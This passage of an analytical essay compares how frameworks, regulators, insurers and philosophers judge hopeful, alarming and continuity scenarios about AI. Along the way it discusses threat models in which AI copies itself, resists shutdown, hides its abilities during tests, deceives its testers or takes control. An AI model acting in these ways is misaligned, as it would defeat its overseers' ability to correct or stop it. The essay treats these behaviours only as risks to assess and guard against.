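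OpenAI was stricter about an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, which is much of what Juno does. It thought the threat models, or accounts of how this ability would lead to harm, weren't mature enough. It therefore listed the ability as a "research category", along with hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. OpenAI has committed to working out the threat models and developing better tests for these categories, and it may track them fully later. So when a mechanism is missing, OpenAI researches the risk instead of dismissing it, which seems right. The weakness is that OpenAI decides when a threat model is mature, and it has a commercial reason not to hurry.

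The framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would revise the framework. In November, OpenAI was still rating new models in the same three categories, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

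### What Europe asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to develop scenarios for systemic risks. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this and other legal requirements.

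The European list and OpenAI's own list differ. OpenAI's framework has no category for manipulation, and it treats most of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control as topics for further research. The document for regulators covers both manipulation and loss of control, as OpenAI says in its announcement.

OpenAI looks for a causal pathway before it tracks a risk, whereas the EU names the risk and has the company work out the pathway. The EU's approach is better for a danger that few people have studied, because under OpenAI's a company could put off tracking a risk indefinitely by never looking into how it might happen. But a company that has to write a scenario for a risk it doesn't believe in may well include little detail.

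### A car bomb in Atlanta

American insurers work with much more detail. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government asks them how much they would lose in a hypothetical attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scenario from the 2024 survey. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, September 19, 2023, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a specified street corner in Atlanta. A light wind from the southwest carries the caesium about ten kilometres across named neighbourhoods. The insurers have to estimate property damage, business interruption costs and injured workers' claims.

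The hour and the wind are causal details here, because the insurers need to know how much they would pay, though in a forecast of terrorism they would be circumstantial. At eleven on a Tuesday the offices are full, so more workers are hurt, and the wind determines which buildings become unusable. Whether a detail is causal therefore depends on the question. Someone asking how large a loss would be can fairly demand places and times, while someone asking only whether an attack could happen cannot. The year matters much less. The date had already passed when the insurers received the survey, so nobody could have mistaken it for a prediction.

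The insurers also didn't have to say how likely the attack was. The probability of a bomb at that exact corner and hour is almost zero, however worried one should be about such bombs in general.

Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI, but with probabilities. One group would write a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group with insurance experience would estimate how likely the catastrophe was over some period and how much damage it would do, and would keep revising those estimates in light of real events. An agency would collect the estimates, publish them with the story and produce the next story.

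The conjunction rule is a problem here too. The paper raises the question of which parts of a story are "sufficient" for judging how often such an event would happen and how bad it would be. One workable answer is to use less detail for frequency than for severity. Underwriters could estimate how often any radioactive bomb would go off in any large city, then use the street corner, the hour and the wind only to estimate the cost.

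### The point where someone could have stopped it

Carpenter and colleagues define the kind of story they want as a series of events joined by actions, each taken by a person, a machine or nature. The story must include every relevant event in between. In a counterfactual story, the catastrophe must also depend on something a person or an AI did earlier, and they must have been able to prevent it by acting differently.

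Their analysis of the model leads them to favour stories with plenty of this causal detail, and with "mitigative" detail about what would limit the damage. An underwriter who knows which action the disaster depends on can ask how often people act that way, and a regulator can see what to require. The Juno story includes such an action, because the company could have given the monitoring to a different system. A story in which a superintelligence wins whatever anyone does has little of this detail, since the only action that could be changed to prevent the disaster is the decision to build it.

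One of the paper's own AI examples is less evenly detailed. A terrorist gets an AI's help to make a nerve agent and spreads it on New York subway trains. The story gives the month, the time of day, the number of carriages and the number of passengers in them. It covers the chemistry much more briefly, saying that the terrorist "gains access to a laboratory" that has everything needed and follows the AI's instructions. An underwriter would most want detail about that step, because it probably determines whether the attack happens.

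Evidence on such steps also goes out of date. The paper cites a 2024 exercise in which RAND had teams of researchers plan biological attacks and found that a language model made little difference. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 OpenAI was rating its new models High for biological and chemical abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating means the models can give novices meaningful help with known weapons, so an underwriter who had priced the story in 2024 would have to reprice it.

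### Why the writers don't set the price

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves one from the last group to the second. Their simplest model treats catastrophes as arriving at random at some average rate, each with a loss of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the rate stays constant and doesn't affect the size of the losses, the average loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average size.

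Suppose, with invented numbers, that history contains one kind of AI accident, which costs $1 billion and happens every ten years, for an average loss of $100 million a year. Then someone writes a story about a $100 billion catastrophe, and underwriters expect one every 200 years. That adds $500 million a year, bringing the average annual loss to $600 million, so anyone who relied on history alone would have underestimated the risk by a factor of six. People make this mistake when they assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has happened so far. The paper calls it the Lucretius problem, a name it takes from the writer Nassim Taleb.

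A persuasive story can cause a larger error in the other direction. If it convinced the underwriters to expect the catastrophe every 20 years, it would add $5 billion a year instead of $500 million.

The model's analysis and the experiments on how causal stories persuade people both support keeping the two groups independent. An author who has spent weeks removing every obstacle from the plot is badly placed to judge how many there were. Independence doesn't fully solve this, because the underwriters still have to read the story, and it may persuade them too. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend analysing several kinds of risk in parallel. This may help, because someone who estimates the likelihood of forty catastrophes side by side will notice if the estimates add up to an implausible two catastrophes a year.

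They also think the process would calm some fears, because some stories will look improbable once the steps are written down. That depends on how well the underwriters can judge such steps, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

### How large should a step be?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further in quantifying scenarios. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, using invented figures, if 50 gangs each made four attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeeded and each success did $2 million of damage, the total would be $40 million a year.

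They first estimate this for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that reached a given score on a test. The experts give ranges, and a computer samples from them many times to produce a range for the total. The result is a claim someone can act on, such as a 90% chance that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if models pass a given score.

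An attack's chance of success depends on the probability of each tactic in a sequence, so risk assessors have to decide how finely to divide the attack. Murray and colleagues want "discrete, measurable steps". They contrast their approach with a formula with only three steps: the ability exists, someone misuses it, and harm results.

If the steps are too coarse, readers can't see the separate judgements behind an estimate. Suppose two experts both give an attack a 20% chance of success. The first thinks attackers have a 25% chance of breaking into the network and, once inside, an 80% chance of doing damage. The second thinks they have an 80% chance of getting in and a 25% chance of doing damage. If a new AI model then makes breaking in almost certain, the first expert should raise the estimate to about 80%, but the second only to about 25%.

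Very fine steps cause a different problem, because people may have different attackers in mind at each one. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. An expert who considers each step separately will say 50%, the average, and five steps at 50% give a 3% chance of success. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

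which is ten times higher. Nearly everyone who gets past the first step is skilled, so the second step should have a probability of 82%, and the later ones about 90%. With only two steps the same mistake would give 25% instead of 41%. Conditional probabilities would avoid the error, but the more steps there are, the more often an expert has to remember to adjust them.

A step is probably about the right size when someone can collect evidence on it separately, for example by testing whether a model can break into a well-protected network. Dividing it further only adds guesses. The break-in and the damage in the first example should be two steps, because a test could show that a model is good at one and bad at the other.

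Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control, but the evidence there is much thinner, and Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight properties into one judgement. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a harm, so even a convincing mechanism for it may not fit a risk assessor's method.

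They compare their numbers with aviation, where American regulators require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying. Aircraft engineers can test their parts and study decades of flights, but AI risk assessors have little data on real harm. They rely on experts, and sometimes on language models standing in for them, so their estimates may look like the aviation figure without being as trustworthy.

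### Scoring a story for plausibility

Some researchers have left the judgement of plausibility to an AI. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to find promising policies against political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by AI. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, such as giving people more control over their newsfeeds. These can be combined in 2³¹ ways, just over two billion.

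The team started with three short AI-written stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if some combination of measures were in force. A model trained to match the public's ratings then scored each story from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and plausibility. If a story scored below 3 for plausibility, the team dropped that combination of measures. A formula combined the other two scores with the cost of the measures and how much the public liked them.

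Fewer than 0.1% of cases failed the plausibility test, so it had almost no effect on the results. Perhaps nearly all the stories were good. But language models write fluently, and people tend to believe stories that are easy to imagine, so a model that copies human ratings will probably accept a well-written story with a weak mechanism. Plausibility also isn't part of the formula, so a policy that works in a story rated 3 counts as much as one that works in a story rated 5. In a stricter test, reviewers would find the least convincing step and score that.

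The team recommends the method only for choosing which policies to examine more closely. It would be a poor way to decide whether to take a scenario seriously.

### Signs to watch for

A government can also act on a scenario without first deciding how plausible it is, by preparing a plan and agreeing in advance what would make it change course. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked the work. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and the researchers advise governments to treat AGI in the same way.

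The review recommends that triggers be "concrete and tied to observable indicators". Its two examples are that governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second needs a definition, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment. Outsiders would also struggle to measure it, and Sarma and colleagues say the companies are best placed to measure it but may not want to share the results.

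OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is more exact. A model reaches it if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator, since AI would have been speeding up research for months before anyone could confirm it. A trigger is most useful when it comes early enough for people to prevent the later steps in the scenario.

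Such thresholds can affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that partly because of this, and partly because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. By November the company was releasing two models at that level with stronger safeguards. A scenario about AI hacking had become a test that helped slow OpenAI down, though OpenAI also set the threshold, judged the results and chose the safeguards.

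### Nobody sets these standards for benefits

OpenAI, the EU and the risk researchers all want to know how each event in a scenario leads to the next, and most also want something measurable along the way. None requires a forecaster to say when a catastrophe will happen. They ask for quantities, places and times only when someone has to estimate the size of the loss.

All of these standards are about harm. The opening of OpenAI's framework describes biological abilities as "unlocking discoveries and cures" and, in the same sentence, warns that they could help people make weapons. The framework then provides a threat model, tests and two thresholds for the weapons, but no further explanation of the cures. In their policy simulation, Barnett and colleagues count the harm a measure prevents and what it costs to carry out, but they don't separately score any benefits of AI that the measure might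 prevent.

This is partly because other people check the claimed benefits later. A drug regulator will want a trial of each new medicine, whether a person or an AI designed it. But the regulator judges one drug at a time, and no one has a similar duty to assess a forecast that AI will end disease.

The methods would work for benefits with little change. Murray and colleagues' calculation could start with the number of drugs that AI designs each year and multiply it by the chance of passing each stage of testing and the number of patients who would get each drug. Triggers would be just as easy to adapt. Sarma and colleagues already suggest that workforce policy could respond to changes in productivity. A health ministry could decide now to fund more sites for later trials if the price of making DNA starts to fall again or more drugs begin to pass their first trials.

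## Should hopeful and alarming scenarios meet the same standard?

Regulators and AI companies ask for a mechanism when someone predicts harm, but hardly ever when someone predicts a benefit. In public arguments, critics often dismiss takeover stories as science fiction but don't question a promise to cure cancer. Neither habit is a good way to decide what to believe, because whether an outcome would be welcome has no effect on how likely it is. The better arguments for different standards are about action, since whether an outcome would be welcome can affect how much evidence someone needs before acting.

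### The case for one standard

Under the conjunction rule, adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable, whether the scenario is hopeful or alarming. Someone who demands stronger evidence for bad news than for good news will end up too hopeful, even if every fact they know is true.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a similar bias in arguments about nanotechnology. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar power, the end of major diseases and the revival of frozen bodies. Critics warned of mind control and of machines that copy themselves and replace humanity. Each side saw how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

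Hopeful and alarming stories about AI also share many steps. Anyone who expects AI to compress a century of biology into a decade must think it can get around slow experiments. If they also say that AI couldn't design a new disease because experiments are slow, they need to explain why slow experiments would prevent the disease but not the cures. Pessimists who think an AI could design microscopic factories after very few experiments can't dismiss cures by saying that biology is complicated. Such an AI could presumably design drugs too. They can still doubt that it would be trying to help, but that is a disagreement about its aims.

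In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that requiring strong proof from only one side, whether proof of harm or proof of safety, can lead to extreme conclusions. He prefers to treat both sides alike and weigh each outcome by its probability. He thinks this justifies great caution about technologies that could transform the world, without any special rule for alarming claims.

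### Hansson's two tests

Hansson used the term "mere possibility arguments" for arguments that draw a conclusion just from the fact that something could happen. In the negative form, A can lead to B and B would be bad, so nobody should do A. In the positive form, A can also lead to B, but B would be good, so somebody should do A.

Such arguments are sometimes sensible. Hansson imagined a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the pistol is loaded, but he should still listen to anyone who says it might be, because he loses nothing by putting it down.

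Anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like. For instance, almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so could almost any alternative. Hansson therefore proposed two tests.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could use them to attack. A defender could answer that armies could also use them to spy, and that countries that know more about each other may be less likely to fight. If the two effects are equally plausible and important, neither is a reason to build or ban the robots.

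The test of alternative causes is to check whether the effect, or an equally important one, would be at least as plausible without the action. For example, critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replied that any useful new technology might do so, including whatever people would fund instead.

A pessimist might claim, without further detail, that nobody should build AI because it could seize control of the world. An optimist can answer, with equally little detail, that AI could also save humanity, perhaps by stopping an engineered plague. The answer is about as plausible as the claim, so the claim fails the test of alternative effects. It can pass if the pessimist adds specific evidence, such as the experiments in which models deceived people. The optimist then needs evidence of similar quality, for example that AI helps people defend against disease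 more than it helps attackers.

Whether the claim that AI will take over passes the test of alternative causes depends on who would have to stop building powerful AI. If nobody builds it, no AI can take over, so the claim passes as an argument for everyone to stop. It is weaker as an argument for one company to stop, because a takeover may be almost as plausible if a rival builds the system instead. AI companies often defend themselves this way, but the defence fails if their rivals are far behind or more careful, or if one company's decision to stop would persuade others to follow.

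Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments like these "weak and preliminary", because fuller considerations will replace them. Hansson also regarded his tests as only a beginning. Such tests are most useful early in an argument, when they quickly show that a claim does not yet have a specific reason to support it.

### Does delaying AI cost lives?

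The philosopher Nick Bostrom is well known for his warnings about AI, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mostly makes the opposite case. He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

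His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine keeps their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they live for about another 1,400 years, unless AI kills everyone immediately. If the probability of that is x, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

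which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The limit is so high because of the 1,400-year figure. If AI medicine added only 20 years, leaving people with 60 years to live, the limit would fall to 33%, so readers have good reason to ask how the medicine would work. Bostrom's introduction describes regrown brain cells and restored joints, but not the trials, factories and clinics that would bring them to patients.

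However, doubts about the medicine weaken the conclusion less than one might expect. Suppose AI has only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and that otherwise anyone who survives its arrival has 40 years left, as before. The survivors' average is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit is still 77%. A small chance of an enormous benefit dominates this calculation, much as a small chance of extinction dominates the calculations of people who want to stop AI. Anyone who distrusts one of these arguments because its probability is speculative should distrust the other equally.

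The claim that each day of delay leads to 170,000 deaths also has to pass Hansson's tests. Delay could have the opposite effect and save lives by giving researchers time to make AI safer. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, as many as die in 470 days. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from its first day. Bostrom's fuller models include this trade-off, and in them the best delay is longer when the initial risk is higher, though usually less than ten years.

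Applying the test of alternative causes further lowers the estimated harm from delay. Hansson discussed a promise that nanotechnology would remove salt from seawater cheaply. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would achieve this, so the promise was a reason to fund research in general, not nanotechnology in particular. Similarly, ordinary research and less powerful AI will probably produce some of the cures that people expect from superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence causes only the deaths that nothing else would have prevented. Bostrom also considers futures in which people live longer without advanced AI.

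### Acting before there is proof

People who argue for a lower standard for alarming scenarios usually appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies this to AI. It accepts that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but argues that alarm among leading experts is enough to trigger the principle, because people might get only one chance to keep control. It compares their position with that of the small island states in the 1990s climate negotiations, which said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, took the opposite view,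 complaining that a proposed Californian AI law would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about imaginary threats.

People can act on weak evidence without believing more than it supports. If a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent $1 trillion of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the damage is above 0.1%. A forecaster who makes a convincing case for a 1% chance has justified the precaution, even though the damage is still very unlikely.

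The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is that missed benefits can be irreversible too, as they are for Bostrom's patients. Someone who dies of cancer during a pause in AI development gains nothing when the pause ends. But humanity could still build AI after a pause, and could not recover from extinction. So irreversibility is a better reason to delay AI on limited evidence than to give it up forever, and it gives no reason to relax the standard for scenarios whose harms people could repair.

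Another objection is that people can invoke precaution against anything. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says the precautionary principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A rule against anything that might lead to mass death would forbid both building AI and banning it, since a ban might leave people without a defence against some future plague.

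The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that this version of the principle is a straw man. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom balanced. When they are balanced, the principle doesn't help. For example, banning an insecticide can protect farm workers but also let malaria spread, and people have to weigh the two some other way. A reader who thinks AI is about as likely to save humanity as to destroy it is in the same position.

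### How much evidence does a threat need?

A precautionary principle has to include a knowledge condition to avoid Sunstein's problem. This condition states how much evidence a threat needs before precaution applies. The encyclopedia describes proposals from the philosophers David Resnik, Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel and the economist Alan Randall. It also describes one from the Wingspread statement, which came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists.

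| Proposal | Evidence the threat needs |
|---|---|
| Wingspread | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven. |
| Resnik | There must be scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as a precedent, an analogy or a good fit with what people know. |
| Gardiner | The outcome must be realistic, though nobody has to know its probability. |
| Randall | There must be credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat. |
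| Steel | People should use the least demanding standard under which the principle doesn't recommend against its own precautions. |

None of these requires a complete mechanism, but a mere possibility isn't enough either. The threat from nanoparticles qualifies. Asbestos fibres have killed people by damaging their lungs, so it is reasonable to suspect that other tiny particles might do similar harm, even before anyone has worked out how. Swarms of self-copying robots that consume the Earth don't qualify, even though that story is more detailed, because there are serious doubts about whether anyone could build them.

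An AI takeover falls somewhere between the two. Experiments give a specific reason to worry that AI systems might deceive the people who test them, but there is no comparable evidence that an AI could defeat a government that resisted it.

Randall thinks the remedy should match the threat and the evidence. He would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat. Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies is one such remedy, because it imposes a fairly small burden and could show whether models hide their aims. A permanent worldwide ban on powerful AI would impose a far larger burden and prevent much of the evidence from ever appearing, so its supporters should explain more fully how a takeover would succeed.

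Gardiner recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case only under certain conditions, one of which is that people care fairly little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. That is reasonable to assume of someone buying insurance, but not of someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure. So whether Gardiner's principle applies to AI depends partly on how credible the cures are. People who cite cures as a reason not to slow down AI should be able to answer the same questions about cures that they ask about takeover.

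### Who has to explain?

According to the Wingspread statement, whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof, not the public. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proposer needn't prove with certainty that the activity is safe, only meet some agreed threshold. One advantage is that this gives companies a reason to look for dangers. If a product counts as safe until someone else proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to learn about its dangers.

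In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom gives a further reason to expect more from AI developers. Bostrom's heart patient can choose to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent or the interests of future generations. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but thought its implications worth exploring.

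To consent to a risk, people need an honest account of both what they might gain and what they might lose. A company that justifies the risk by promising cures therefore owes the public an explanation of how those cures would come about.

But people who want to stop AI are proposing an action too. A treaty that closed data centres around the world would cost a great deal and might fail, so its supporters should explain who would enforce it and what would happen if a country cheated. The encyclopedia describes a suggestion that the two sides share the burden of proof, with opponents of an activity giving some evidence that it could cause serious harm and proponents providing information about how it works. This division suits AI because the companies know the most about their models.

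The extra burden therefore depends on what someone wants to do or impose on others, not on whether their forecast is hopeful or alarming. Someone who only makes a prediction needs enough evidence to make it believable.

### Do good outcomes need more to go right?

Soares thinks AI could cause ruin in many ways, while survival requires many things to go right. If so, a hopeful forecaster has more steps to defend. But the number of steps depends on the claim. Very little has to happen for AI to help some patients, while the catastrophe Carlsmith describes requires all six of his premises to be true.

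Whether people can try again after a failure matters at least as much. Suppose each new drug has an even chance of curing a disease. If researchers can try four drugs and the results are independent, their chance of finding a cure is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Multiplying the chances of success as if each stage allowed only one attempt would badly underestimate the benefits of AI.

Safeguards against a takeover might have to work the first time, because an AI that had taken control could prevent any further attempts. Hopeful and alarming scenarios differ in this way, but not always. If an escaped AI were weak enough for people to catch, they could fix the flaw it had exploited. Forecasters of both kinds of scenario should therefore say which steps would let people try again.

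### Expecting nothing much to change

Many people doubt that AI will either take over or end disease, and expect life to continue much as it does now. That expectation is also a scenario, and it depends on claims about causes. But they are seldom asked to explain how it would happen, because it hardly sounds like a forecast.

"Much as now" could mean that current trends continue or that work stays roughly the same. In the year to November 2026, AI agents became far better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If that trend continues, work will probably change a great deal. For work to stay roughly the same, the trend must slow or something must limit its effect on work. Perhaps research will become much harder, investors will lose patience, or models will remain too unreliable for important jobs. Perhaps organisations will be slow to use them, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.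 Each of these is a mechanism that other people can look for evidence against.

A forecast of continuity also combines several claims: that AI won't take over, that it won't transform medicine or the economy, and that nobody will use it to start a devastating pandemic. Someone who thinks each of these upheavals is unlikely may still be too confident that none of them will happen.

Still, history gives considerable support to people who expect continuity. Most years resemble the year before, and forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment by 2026 were right. This record is a strong reason to expect continuity over the next year, but a much weaker one over several decades. If the chance of a great upheaval were 2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding one would be about 90% over five years but only about 45% over forty. The longer the period, the more a forecast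 of continuity needs reasons beyond the fact that no upheaval has happened yet.

The point affects practical decisions too. Titotal, the physicist who criticised the curves behind AI 2027, worried that people were basing serious life decisions on poor models. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. An admirer of the critique replied that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who stays in their job is relying on a model too, perhaps just the rule of thumb that staying put usually works out. There may also be no plan that suits every future. A person who wants to influence AI policy might go straight into government if human-level AI were a few years away, but spend years building expertise if it were thirty.

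The reply is right that inaction needs a justification, but an explicit model isn't necessarily a better guide than a rule of thumb, which at least has many people's experience behind it. A sensible compromise is to favour steps that would do little harm if AI progress turned out to be slow. One of the reply's examples, saving less for a few years, is easy for some people to reverse but not for others.

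Bostrom writes that there is no "risk-free baseline", because without superintelligence people would go on dying and other dangers would remain. A government that leaves AI alone is also choosing a course of action, and it relies on a forecast even if nobody has written it down.

### The same checks for all three

The table applies the same checks to three general claims: that AI will take control from humanity, that it will end most disease within about a decade of becoming powerful enough, and that it will change life fairly little over the next twenty years.

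| Check | Takeover | Great benefit | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the essential steps named? | Mostly. Accounts include hidden aims, escape, gaining power over governments and managing without people. | Yes for medicine, from discovery to delivery, but much less for ending poverty or keeping the peace. | Rarely. Many people don't say whether AI will stop improving or will improve without changing much. |
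| Are the obstacles answered? | Partly. The weakest answer is about how an AI would defeat people who resisted it. | Partly. Amodei has better answers for slow research than for slow trials and weak institutions. | Partly. Slow organisations could delay change, but competition might force them to hurry. |
| Is there evidence for each step? | There is some for deception, mixed evidence for self-copying and almost none for defeating governments. | There is some that AI speeds up discovery, but little that patients get treatments sooner. | Earlier technologies spread slowly and AI's economic effects are still small, but its abilities are improving quickly. |
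| Have people considered alternatives? | Sometimes. AI 2027 has a second ending in which people keep control. | Sometimes. Amodei has written separately about the dangers. | Seldom, because people tend to treat continuity as the default. |
| What would be an early sign? | An AI copies itself and avoids shutdown in a realistic test. | DNA becomes cheaper to make, and more new drugs pass their trials. | AI's abilities level off, or keep growing while jobs and economic growth barely change. |
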